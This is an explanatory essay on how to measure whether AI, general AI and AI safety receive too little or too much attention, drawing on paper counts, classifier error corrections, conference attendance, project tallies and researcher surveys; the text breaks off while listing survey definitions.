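# Is artificial intelligence neglected? How to measure the attention that AI and general AI receive

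## What it means to call AI neglected, and what can be measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is both a field of research that began in the 1950s and the technology it has produced, from chess programs to chatbots. Few subjects get more attention. Companies worldwide invested $581.7 billion in AI in 2025, 130% more than the year before. Generative AI, which produces text and images on request, reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. These figures come from Stanford University's yearly report on the field, as summarised in *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026).

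Some writers still complain of neglect. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes AI risks as "severely neglected in comparison to many other world problems". Others complain that general AI, one part of the subject, gets far too much attention, or that it is not a subject for science at all. These views mostly don't contradict each other, because the writers are talking about different things and judging them by different standards, often without saying which.

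### AI, general AI and AI safety

AI as a whole includes both the research field and the technology, including narrow systems built for one task. The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, although people use it as if it did. If she is right, a total for "AI research" combines things with little in common. One can still count what authors themselves call AI, and the existing totals are mostly counts of this kind.

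Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, but definitions vary. Wang and Goertzel, in *What Is the Matter Here?*, use the term for research that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability, one that can extend to fundamentally new areas. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". The same article describes a scale that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, on which ChatGPT already ranked as "emerging" AGI. Because the definitions are so loose, people disagree about whether AGI exists yet. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that recent claims to have reached it depend on redefining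 the term.

AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing unintended or serious harm. Narrow definitions cover only catastrophes, such as people losing control of very capable systems, while broad ones include much more. *Brainrot* (2026), a review of safety research on generative AI, found that "information hazards" were the most common safety topic at the leading conferences. AI safety also overlaps with AI ethics, which studies some of the same harms under another name. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examines 69,290 conference papers, partly to see whether researchers use the vocabulary of safety or of ethics when they write about harm to people.

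The claim that only a few thousand people work on AI could refer to AI as a whole, AI safety or AGI. It is false for AI as a whole, because NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, accepted 5,286 papers in 2025 alone, and most such papers have several authors. It may well be true for AI safety, since 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from AGI. But that depends on how safety work is defined. *Brainrot* counts more than 2,000 safety papers in 2025 at a handful of conferences, and it probably took more than a few thousand people to write them. Nobody can judge the claim for AGI without first defining what counts as working on it. Much of the staff of the largest AI companies qualifies if building ever more capable chatbots counts, but the number could be tiny if only designs for a complete artificial mind count.

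### Who says what

The oldest complaint of neglect comes from researchers who wanted to build general intelligence and thought their own field had dropped the subject. *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), a collection of papers by such researchers, quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said in 2000 that "only a small community" had concentrated on general intelligence. In the opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that general intelligence had been the field's original focus, but that not many researchers still worked on it directly. They wrote that it had acquired "a bit of a bad reputation", as if it were comparable to building a perpetual motion machine. They thought it should be the primary focus of AI research.

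They were promoting their own system, so they were hardly neutral. But the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave Scientific American a similar account: the term AGI caught on among scientists frustrated by what they saw as a narrowing of the field in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, remembers the label as a put-down of everyone else's research, some of which, like teaching computers to play games, later helped advance machine intelligence.

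Advocates of AI safety make a separate claim, that too few people work on it. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) estimated the number in January 2023 at about 400 full-time equivalents worldwide. Existential risks are those of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of control over the future. The estimate from 80,000 Hours has since risen to a few thousand, which the organisation still considers far too few given the changes it expects. Its numbers are worth checking, because it exists to steer people towards such work. Some journalists outside the field have reached a similar view. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) wrote in March, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and that investment in their jobs looked like "a rounding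 error" beside the money for more powerful systems. The shortage might last, because the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety, as industry insiders said in September in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026).

On 14 October 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that large sums connected to AI safety were going into election campaigns. A cause can have too few researchers and still have plenty of campaign money, so anyone who calls AI safety neglected has to specify who is neglecting it.

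Some writers think AGI gets too much attention. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* (2025) objects to a "disproportionate focus on AGI", which in the institute's view helps companies raise money and gives governments an excuse to ignore how current systems affect people. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) want the field to pursue several specific goals instead. Lindsay (November 2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, called the excitement "white hot" and said it made him suspicious.

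The complaint that AGI gets too much attention predates the recent chatbots. A LessWrong page on AGI scepticism records that the philosopher Daniel Dennett considered AGI risk an "imprudent pastime" because it distracts from more immediate threats, and that Alfred Nordmann held ethical concern to be a scarce resource that should not be wasted on unlikely futures. If the supply of concern is fixed, as Nordmann assumes, too much attention to AGI means too little for something else. But if the supply can grow, a critic would have to show that talk of AGI has in fact displaced other work. AI Now goes further and holds that warnings about existential risk promote the industry by making its products look all-powerful. On that view, some of the people who say AI is neglected are adding to the excess attention.

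The harshest critics deny that AGI is a scientific subject. *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, MIT Technology Review, 30 October 2025) calls a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the milder charge that the goal's vagueness worsens bad science already present in the field. A paper count cannot settle any of this, and if Heaven is right, it makes little sense to ask whether scientists neglect AGI.

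These people don't all fit into two camps. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes the wider argument over AI as one among many competing voices, and the same is true of the argument over attention. Someone can think that AGI gets too much talk and that the safety of existing systems gets too little research. The 2007 volume could have been right at the time about a shortage that has since ended.

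### What a test needs

A subject is neglected if it receives less attention than some stated standard requires. Attention can mean papers, money, working time, news coverage or public concern. Testing a claim of neglect requires a count, a total to compare it with (the denominator), a standard and a period. Most people who argue about neglect give a count but leave out at least one of the others.

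Even the count of people working on existential risks from AI depends on who is included. 80,000 Hours estimates a few thousand, but also cites a 2025 analysis that found 1,100. The organisation thinks 1,100 may be too low because the analysis included only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as doing AI safety.

AI research has grown so fast that a topic can gain many papers without gaining a larger share of the field. The figures in *Whose Safety?* for three large conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, add up to 3,669 papers in 2020 and 12,319 in 2025, so a topic that only kept its share would have had about 3.4 times as many papers. Safety followed a similar pattern. In the *Brainrot* figures, safety papers more than tripled, from about 600 in 2022 to over 2,000 in 2025, while their share of all papers at the examined conferences rose from about 9% to about 12%. The share is a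 better measure of how researchers divide their effort, while the raw number better reflects how much work gets done.

The choice of period can be just as misleading. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at the same three conferences from 2019 on, and counted 4.2% as AI safety. That average hides a rise from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Someone who concluded in 2019 that machine learning researchers ignored safety was about right, but would need to check again now.

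Most of the disagreement is about what to compare AI with. Olson compares spending on safety with spending on more powerful AI. Pennachin and Goertzel compared AGI research with the founding aim of their field. 80,000 Hours compares the few thousand people it counts as working on the gravest risks from AI with the staff of organisations in other causes, such as the Nature Conservancy, an environmental group with 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization, which has over 8,000. This last comparison is rough because it sets people who focus on particular risks from one technology beside everyone on an organisation's payroll, whatever their job. It conveys the order of magnitude, but estimating how many people the problem needs also requires a view about how likely and how bad the harm is.

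The choice of standard gives "neglected" three different senses:

- A subject is neglected in the absolute sense when it gets less than some fixed amount that the work requires.
- It is neglected in the relative sense when it gets less than comparable subjects do, or less than its share of importance would suggest.
- It is neglected in the marginal sense when one more person or dollar would achieve more there than elsewhere.

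People easily confuse these meanings. 80,000 Hours reasons that AI risks are neglected compared with other problems, and so each additional person can make a bigger difference. This moves from relative to marginal neglect, and it holds only if extra people in a small field can find useful work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports that many research fellowships in the field accept fewer than 3% of applicants, a figure from its author's own unpublished research, and that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should finish such programmes in 2026. That is about twice the 1,100 people in the 2025 headcount. A small field can therefore still turn most applicants away. Yet many of the same fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, so the limit is something other than the number of places, perhaps a shortage of applicants they judge good enough. If so, an extra applicant chosen at random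 may add almost nothing, while an exceptional one may add quite a lot.

### Five kinds of evidence

Papers are the most direct record of what researchers work on. One can count them in conference proceedings or in a bibliographic database, a searchable catalogue of scholarly publications. With tens of thousands of papers, the ones on the subject are usually selected by a classifier, a program that sorts papers by their text, often by the title and abstract alone. Paper counts miss the research that companies don't publish, which is a serious gap because companies do so much of the research in this field. They also give a trivial paper the same weight as an important one.

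Surveys can show what researchers think of a subject, which papers cannot, so they bear directly on the old complaint that AGI has a bad reputation. In a 2025 survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, which the AI Now Institute cites against the companies, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. But that is a judgement about one method, and a researcher who holds it could still work full-time on general intelligence by another route. Nor does worry about AI's risks translate into much research on them. The median respondent in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a comparable disaster, according to 80,000 Hours, yet safety papers remain a small minority of what the field publishes.

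Spending shows what people will give up for a subject, so it is harder to fake than enthusiasm. But people spend for different reasons. Investors put $581.7 billion into AI because they expected a return, so the sum is weak evidence of whether anyone is studying the questions that will not make money. Totals also depend on which spending is visible. Lynch warns that comparisons of private investment probably understate what China spends, because much of the Chinese money comes through state funds.

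News counts measure what outlets publish. They don't measure whether anyone read the stories or became concerned, and they don't separate praise from criticism. A simple count would treat Heaven's essay against AGI, for example, as one more sign of interest in AGI. Assessing the charge of over-coverage therefore also requires reading a sample of the stories.

Opinion polls reach people who never read those stories. In the global survey that Lynch reports, 59% of people felt optimistic about AI's benefits and 52% were nervous about it, so some must have been both. These answers show what people think once an interviewer raises the subject, but they don't measure salience, which is how readily an issue comes to mind and how highly people rank it against other concerns. Someone may tell a pollster that AI makes her nervous but rarely think about it otherwise.

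## Counting research papers on AI

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) counts the world's AI papers every year for its AI Index. Its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a total of about 258,000 papers in English for 2024, up from about 102,000 in 2013. AI accounts for 40.9% of all computer science papers, so it is hard to argue that computer scientists neglect it. But totals vary widely, mostly because of choices that anyone who counts papers has to make. An earlier edition of the same report gave 496,000 papers for a single year, while a search for the phrase "artificial intelligence" finds only about 53,000 for 2024.

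### From a catalogue to a total

Counting papers requires a bibliographic database. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), Stanford HAI uses OpenAlex, an open catalogue of more than 260 million publications. OpenAlex includes journal articles, conference papers and preprints, which authors post online before or without peer review. Web of Science, a commercial catalogue, is more selective. A bigger catalogue raises the count for nearly every subject, so raw totals from different databases are hard to compare.

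Counting AI papers also requires a definition of AI, and the simplest is to rely on the authors' own words. *A Half-Century of Artificial Intelligence* (Pernici, Stancu and Marinescu, 2025) searched Web of Science for papers with "artificial intelligence" in the title, abstract or keywords, and found 52,908 for 2024. That is about a fifth of Stanford HAI's total, even though the search also covered medicine, education and other fields outside computer science. The search misses a paper about a neural network that recognises tumours if its authors never use the phrase.

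Searching for a phrase can also distort the trend. Pernici and colleagues found 41% more papers in 2024 than in 2023, a year in which Stanford HAI's count rose by 6.3%. Some of the 41% increase was probably real, because doctors and teachers had new chatbots to write about. But some probably came from researchers who would once have written only "machine learning" and now add the more fashionable term.

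Stanford HAI instead defines AI by 2,369 topics in the Computer Science Ontology, a map of about 15,000 research topics that an algorithm built from 16 million publications. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which supplied the AI Index's counts until 2024, trained a classifier on arXiv, a preprint repository where authors and editors tag papers by subject. Its definition of AI is therefore roughly what people on arXiv call AI. Broad definitions include some surprising subjects. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), which used CSET's data, lists 12,052 AI papers from 2022 under "process management" and about 9,200 under control theory. Anyone who shares Bender's doubt that AI is a coherent set of technologies could cite that list as support.

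The classifier then has to apply the definition to hundreds of thousands of papers that nobody will read for the purpose. Stanford HAI's program, the CSO Classifier, works from the title and abstract in three steps:

1. It looks for direct mentions of topics in the ontology.
2. It looks for related topics that the text does not name, using word embeddings, which represent words as numbers so that words with similar meanings get similar numbers.
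3. It merges the two sets of topics, removes outliers and adds the broader areas to which the remaining topics belong.

A paper on prompt engineering can therefore count as AI even if its abstract never mentions AI. But the program only processes papers that OpenAlex's own model has already labelled as computer science. AI papers can be lost at both steps, so if each step kept 90% of the AI papers that reached it, only 81% would remain.

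The same work may be counted more than once because it can appear as a preprint, a conference paper and a longer journal article. CSET merged several catalogues and removed duplicates by comparing the details of each record. Stanford HAI dates each publication by its latest version, so a preprint from December 2023 that a journal printed the following spring counts towards 2024. In country totals, a paper with authors in the United States and China counts once for each country, which is reasonable but makes the sum of the country totals larger than the world total.

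The choice of denominator can change a percentage more than changes in research do. Machine learning made up 75.7% of AI publications in 2023 according to Stanford HAI's 2025 edition, and 37% in 2024 according to the 2026 edition, even though the number of machine learning papers rose from about 184,000 to 196,000. One paper can carry several topic labels. The older percentage was divided by the number of papers, while the newer one matches the number of machine learning labels divided by the number of all labels. Divided by papers, the 2024 figure would be 76%.

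Finally, databases can take until the middle of a year to capture the previous year's papers, so Stanford HAI stopped its 2025 count at 2023. Details such as a paper's country can arrive even later. The share of AI papers with no known country rose from about 21% in 2023 to 39% in 2024, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the records. The apparent fall in China's share of AI papers over the same period, from 23.2% to 17.8%, is therefore weak evidence that Chinese researchers did anything differently.

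### Growth, compared with the rest of science

From 102,000 papers to 258,000 in eleven years is a factor of about 2.53. The yearly rate is the eleventh root of that number, minus one:

(258,000 ÷ 102,000)^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 0.088, or about 9% a year.

Dropping 2024, in case its records are incomplete, still gives about 9%.

All of science is growing too, so some of this increase would have happened even if researchers had shown no special interest in AI. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) allows a rough comparison. Between 2010 and 2021, the number of AI papers in journals grew to about 2.5 times its starting level, while AI's share of all journal papers rose from 1.5% to 2.5%. These figures imply that the total number of journal papers grew by a factor of about 1.5, or 3% to 4% a year, compared with nearly 9% a year for AI papers. AI papers therefore grew more than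 twice as fast as journal papers overall, from a small base.

The change was larger in computer science. AI's share of papers was 21.6% in 2013, which implies about 370,000 papers on everything else that year. The same calculation gives about 373,000 for 2024, so on these figures almost all the net growth in computer science papers over those eleven years was in AI. Other areas may also have grown, because researchers in hardware, software engineering and other fields now write papers that count as AI. For example, a database researcher who adds a neural network to her system may have her papers counted as AI even though her subject has barely changed.

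AI's share of computer science papers fell from 41.8% to 40.9% in the latest year because the number of other papers grew faster. Late records could easily explain a one-year dip, and it would take several more years of decline to show that the rise had ended.

AI's share of research also depends heavily on the denominator. In 2021 AI made up 2.5% of the world's journal papers and 17.8% of its conference papers, and by 2023 it made up over 40% of computer science publications. Advocates can therefore make AI look small or dominant by choosing which share to cite. The journal figure comes closest to showing whether science as a whole neglects AI, though it leaves out the conferences where much of the field publishes.

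### Why the editions disagree

The AI Index has changed its sources and methods several times, so comparing its past editions is a good way to see how much the method affects the count. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) gives the highest total. In the table, the figures of about 240,000, 203,000 and 243,000 are calculated from growth rates that Stanford HAI gave, and the rest are totals it published.

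| Edition | What it searched | 2010 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | CSET's merged catalogue, English only | 162,444 | 334,497 | | | |
| 2023 | The same catalogue, English and Chinese | about 200,000 | 496,010 | | | |
| 2024 | CSET's revised catalogue and classifier, English only | about 88,000 | about 240,000 | 242,290 | | |
| 2025 | OpenAlex, computer science only, English only | | | about 203,000 | 242,740 | |
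| 2026 | OpenAlex, computer science only, English only | | | | about 243,000 | 257,890 |

Between the 2022 and 2023 editions, CSET began using Chinese keywords to find Chinese-language papers, and the total for 2021 rose by 161,500. Some of the added papers were English ones from 2021 that had reached the databases late. But the number of AI theses from 2021 rose from about 1,100 to nearly 30,000, and the addition of Chinese theses is a better guess at the reason than late indexing, which is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

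In the next edition the total for 2021 fell by half. CSET had gone back to counting only English papers. It had also dropped two large catalogues, Dimensions and the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, added OpenAlex, the Lens and Semantic Scholar, and rewritten its classifier. Stanford HAI said the numbers differed "slightly" from the previous year's. Language explains only part of the fall, because the 2022 and 2024 editions both counted only English papers but gave totals for 2010 of 162,444 and about 88,000. Delays in adding papers to the databases can't explain that difference, since everything from 2010 had long been included. That leaves the changes to the catalogues and the classifier, and the published figures don't separate their effects.

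The editions differ much less on growth. Yearly growth from 2010 to 2021 was about 7% in the 2022 edition, 9% in the 2023 edition and 9% to 10% in the 2024 edition. The growth rate is therefore uncertain by a few percentage points, while the number of AI papers is uncertain by a factor of two.

The growth rate still depends on the period measured. *The state of global AI research*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), counts about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022 and finds that yearly output grew by 121% over that period. That is about 17% a year, nearly double the long-run rate, because the count begins near the start of the boom.

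### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Every classifier lets in some papers that don't belong and misses some that do. Precision is the share of selected papers that truly belong. Recall is the share of all the papers that belong that the classifier selected. With both numbers, one can correct a total:

true count = selected papers × precision ÷ recall

Multiplying the number of papers a classifier found by its precision removes those that aren't about AI. Dividing the result by its recall accounts for the AI papers it missed. If Stanford HAI's program had a precision of 85% and a recall of 80%, 219,300 of its 258,000 papers would be about AI. These would be 80% of the true total, which would be about 274,000.

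Those two percentages are invented for the example. The appendix to Stanford HAI's 2025 edition explains the method in some detail but gives neither figure. If each is between 80% and 95%, the true total could be anywhere from about 217,000 to 306,000. When precision and recall are equal, the errors cancel and the total is right, even though many individual papers are misclassified.

Errors that stay the same from year to year also cancel out of a growth rate, which may be one reason the editions agree better on growth. But the errors may change over time. The version of the ontology that Stanford HAI used in 2025 added over 150 AI topics, which presumably reflect the field's recent vocabulary. If the program now identifies new papers more reliably than old ones, it will overstate growth.

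People measure precision by reading a random sample of the selected papers and counting how many belong. Measuring recall takes more work because they also have to search the rejected papers for ones the classifier missed. For a rare subject, they may read hundreds of rejected papers before they find one that belongs.

Rare subjects also cause a worse problem, because even a low rate of false positives can greatly inflate the count. Suppose 100 of 10,000 papers belong to the subject. A classifier with 90% recall finds 90 of them. If it also wrongly selects 1% of the other 9,900 papers, it adds 99 more. The total is then 189, nearly twice the true number.

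If the subject instead makes up 40% of the collection, as AI does in computer science, the same classifier finds 3,600 of the 4,000 papers that belong and wrongly adds 60 of the other 6,000. Its precision is over 98%, and its total of 3,660 is too low by less than a tenth. Precision depends on how common the subject is, so a figure measured on one collection doesn't apply to another where the subject is rarer.

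If one knows the false-positive rate (the 1% in these examples), a second formula gives the true share directly:

true share = (selected share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

For the rare subject this is (1.89% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), which is 1%, the correct share. But the answer is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate were 1.5%, the same 189 selected papers would imply only about 44 true ones, and if it were 0.5% they would imply about 155. Few people could tell those rates apart without reading thousands of papers. This sensitivity matters little for AI as a whole but a great deal for general AI and for AI safety, which ETO puts at 2% of AI research.

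### What the totals leave out

The largest omission is probably AI in other sciences. Stanford HAI's main count covers only papers that OpenAlex labels as computer science, so it leaves out a paper in a biology journal that uses machine learning to predict the shapes of proteins. The science chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* fills some of this gap with a separate search of Web of Science, which found 63,547 AI-related papers in the natural sciences in 2024 and about 80,150 in 2025, an increase of 26%. In 2025 such papers made up 8.8% of papers in earth science, 6.5% in the life sciences and 5.8% in the physical sciences (including mathematics). Each share was below 1% in 2010.

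Adding the 2024 papers would raise the year's total by about a quarter, to 321,000, if none were already in the computer science count. Some overlap is likely, which would make the increase smaller. AI research is also growing much faster in the natural sciences than in computer science, at least in the latest year available for each.

These papers may not all show attention to AI itself. Scientists have used machine learning to find patterns in their data for decades, and a geologist who runs satellite images through a ready-made program is studying rocks rather than AI. Other projects put AI at the centre. Aardvark Weather, for example, replaced the whole chain of conventional weather forecasting with a single machine learning system. Both kinds of paper are relevant to how widely scientists use AI. The computer science total is a better measure of how many people study AI itself, although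 it also includes plenty of applied work.

Paper counts also miss most of what happens inside companies. Of the 95 notable AI models from 2025 in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, companies produced 87 on their own and universities produced one. Yet companies accounted for only 11.5% of the 2024 AI publications whose authors' employers were known. The number of the year's 100 most-cited AI papers that came from companies fell from 19 in 2022 to 7 in 2023 and 6 in 2024. Stanford HAI links the drop to competition, with many company laboratories publishing less often or in less detail. As more of the leading research is done inside companies and goes unpublished, paper counts will increasingly understate the attention AI receives. Patent counts capture a little of this work. The number of AI patents granted worldwide rose from 3,866 in 2010 to 131,121 in 2024, but a company can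 also keep a method secret instead of patenting it.

Counting only papers in English affects China's total the most. The 2023 edition shows how many papers a search in Chinese can add, and ETO also leaves out articles that appeared only in Chinese. China still comes first in Stanford HAI's English-only count, so its true lead is probably wider.

The totals also count every paper equally, regardless of its influence. In 2024 about 7% of AI papers had an author in the United States, but 46 of the 100 most-cited papers did. China had 18% of the papers and 41 of the top 100. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and recent papers have had little time to collect them, but they show that a country's share of all papers can differ greatly from its share of influential ones.

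Papers may also become a weaker sign of human attention as they get easier to produce. In 2025 a workshop at the ICLR conference accepted a paper that an AI system called AI Scientist-v2 had generated in full. If such papers become common, the number of papers could grow without more people working on the subject.

### Checking against people

Counts of people have different errors from counts of papers. The AI conferences that Stanford HAI follows had a combined attendance of about 101,000 in 2025. Attendance at NeurIPS, the largest, rose from 16,400 in 2023 to about 26,400 in 2025, and attendance at ICLR rose from about 3,800 to 11,000 over the same period, both much faster than the growth in papers.

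However, attendance is a noisy measure. One person can attend several conferences, and joining online is cheap. Attendance at ICML rose sharply in 2021, probably because the event was virtual that year. Some conferences are held only every other year, and a distant or expensive city may keep people away. Still, attendance at the biggest events has grown so much that the rise in papers is unlikely to be just an effect of better databases.

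Attendance at the smaller conferences fell between 2023 and 2025. It dropped from about 970 to 600 at the main conference on multi-agent systems, from 310 to 270 at the one on automated planning, and from 250 to 180 at the one on knowledge representation, which studies how to store facts in a form that a computer can reason with. These are some of the field's older approaches. The numbers are small and the declines could reflect where the conferences were held, but a researcher in one of these areas might reasonably feel neglected during an AI boom.

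One can also count researchers directly. Zeki Data, a company that identifies AI specialists from their papers, datasets and models, found about 220,500 in the United States in 2025, 50,500 in India and 48,500 in Germany. Stanford HAI lists Zeki's figures for 21 countries, which total about 523,000 people. The list omits China, which publishes more AI papers than any other country. The data include inventors and developers as well as people who write papers, so some of those counted may never have published anything. But even if only one in ten were a researcher in the strict sense, that would be over 50,000 people outside China, many times the few thousand who supposedly work on AI.

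## How much research is about general AI, and what researchers think of it

About one in 700 AI papers from the past decade mentions general AI in its title or abstract. This may not mean that researchers ignore the subject, since several leading AI companies say they are trying to build general AI. The share is low partly because of how people use the term, which a small group first used to identify itself and companies only later adopted as a goal.

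### Where the label came from

The founders of AI in the 1950s hoped to build machines with the full range of human intelligence, so they needed no separate term for general AI. One became useful once most researchers had turned to narrower problems, partly because these are easier to solve and test, and partly because of AI's reputation. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) describes several "winters" that followed exaggerated promises, when funding and confidence fell. Other computer scientists often viewed the field with suspicion. Before deep learning took off, even many machine learning researchers avoided calling their own work "artificial intelligence". AI researchers learned not to speculate about the future and left that to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. So the bad reputation that Pennachin and Goertzel complained of in 2007 was partly the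 reputation of AI as a whole.

Some of the discontent came from the centre of the field. Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and former president of AAAI, argued against the narrow approach in his 2005 essay *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He wrote that real human-level AI would be able to do most of the jobs that people do for pay, and he proposed this as a test. Nilsson wanted researchers to pursue it by building general systems that could learn the jobs, as people do, rather than thousands of special-purpose systems, one per job.

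The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) spread through a smaller group. It was the title of Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 collection, and by 2009 there was an AGI conference. Twenty-one people there answered a survey by Seth Baum and two colleagues about when AGI would arrive.

A 2006 vote at the AI@50 conference gives some idea of what better-known researchers thought. The conference marked the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, where the field began. The organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 voters, 41% said it would take more than fifty years and another 41% said it would never happen. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, by Müller and Bostrom, reprints the results.

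General AI was therefore marginal in the 2000s, in the sense that few people worked on it under that name and most prominent researchers thought it remote or impossible. It wasn't taboo, though. In 2008 AAAI's president commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI, including the possibility of machines that match or surpass human abilities. The panel considered how such machines might affect society rather than how to build them.

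### What a search for the words finds

Raman and colleagues (2025) provide the best available count of AGI papers, 2,545, in *Forecasting Artificial General Intelligence for Sustainable Development Goals*. In January 2025 they searched Dimensions, the large catalogue that CSET once used for its AI totals, for papers from 2015 onwards with any of eleven phrases in the title or abstract. The phrases included "artificial general intelligence", "strong AI", "human level AI", "human-like AI" and several variants of superintelligence (intelligence far beyond the human level).

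Stanford HAI's count of AI papers rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024. If it grew steadily, researchers published about 1.8 million AI papers from 2015 to 2024, and the 2,545 papers equal 0.14% of that total. The comparison is rough because Dimensions covers every subject and Stanford HAI counts only computer science papers, so some of the 2,545 are not among the 1.8 million.

It may be fairer to compare one keyword search with another. Pernici and colleagues found 52,908 papers that used the phrase "artificial intelligence" in 2024 alone, about twenty times as many as Raman and colleagues found for general AI in ten years. Pernici and colleagues also searched a much smaller catalogue, Web of Science. According to Raman and colleagues, Dimensions includes 82% more journals. By either comparison, research papers rarely use the vocabulary of general AI.

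The research may still be common, because a paper can contribute to it without using any of the eleven phrases. Suppose a team finds a way for a language model to retain information from a week earlier. The team may regard this as a step towards AGI, and its employer may pay for it for that reason, but the abstract will probably describe just the memory method and the test scores.

The search can miss even papers entirely about general AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of its kind, asked 2,778 researchers when machines would outperform people at everything. Its abstract uses the terms "superhuman AI" and "advanced AI", and the later journal version uses "high-level machine intelligence", but none of these matches a phrase on the search list.

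The search also picks up papers that have little to do with building general AI. Philosophers use "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind, which can be debated without trying to build anything. "Human-like AI" could describe a friendly chatbot. Other abstracts mention AGI as a distant prospect before turning to another topic.

Raman and colleagues kept 191 papers for study that connected AGI with the United Nations' development goals. Their keywords include smart hospitals, school classrooms and the management of small electricity grids, which shows how broadly the term is used. Raman and colleagues describe such research as "loosely associated" with AGI and acknowledge that much of it may concern narrow AI that is merely becoming more adaptable. The 2,354 papers they left out may well be closer to the subject, since they chose the 191 for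 their link to development.

Correcting for precision and recall, as in the previous section, could change the count a lot. If half of the 2,545 papers were really about general AI, and the search caught one relevant paper in ten, the true number would be about 12,700, or 0.7% of AI papers. Both rates are guesses. If all work on more capable language models counts as AGI research, recall would be far below one in ten and the share would be many times higher. The keyword count is a reasonable measure of how often researchers use the label, but it could be wrong by a factor of ten or more as a measure of how much effort goes into general AI.

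### Projects and company goals

Counting projects by their goals is one way around the vocabulary problem. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, found 45 AGI projects in 30 countries in 2017 and 72 in 37 countries in 2020. People still use the second figure. Bhan (2026) quoted it in March in *AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)*, a guide on a marketing company's website. But the figure predates ChatGPT, and the increase from 45 to 72 could partly reflect a more thorough search.

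A project count also gives large and small projects equal weight. In the 2017 survey, the largest projects were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European effort to simulate the brain, and each counted the same as a project with a handful of people. The count would fall if ten small projects closed, even if OpenAI hired a thousand researchers at the same time.

The largest companies now openly say that they aim to build general AI. The journal version of the survey, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, lists OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that aim to create general human-level or "transformative" AI. *The enchanted loom of artificial general intelligence* (Poo, 2026), an editorial in a scientific journal, describes a "full-blown race" among them. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities, cites two chief executives. Sam Altman of OpenAI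 wrote that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was probably three to five years away. Both men need to attract money and staff, so their timelines deserve some suspicion, but their remarks are much better evidence of what their companies are trying to do.

Judged by its stated aims, a great deal of AI research is about general AI. Paper counts miss most of it because companies publish so little of their work. Few people could still claim that general AI lacks researchers, but a member of the 2007 group could complain that nearly all of them now pursue it through large neural networks, while designs for a complete artificial mind get as little attention as ever. The shrinking attendance at the conference on knowledge representation fits that complaint, though it is only one small conference.

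### When researchers expect general AI

Surveys can reach researchers who never use the label in print. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, whose staff led the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues contacted people who had published in the previous year at six leading conferences and journals, and 15% of them took part. That rate is normal for a survey of this size, but the results could be biased if people with strong views on the subject were more likely to answer. Grace and colleagues report in the journal version that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about bias by age or region, but less so about bias by opinion, because the opinions of people who didn't reply are unknown. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts,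 warns that these surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

Each respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities, for example a 10% chance within ten years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. They described general AI in two ways and put each description to a different group:

- "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
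- "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

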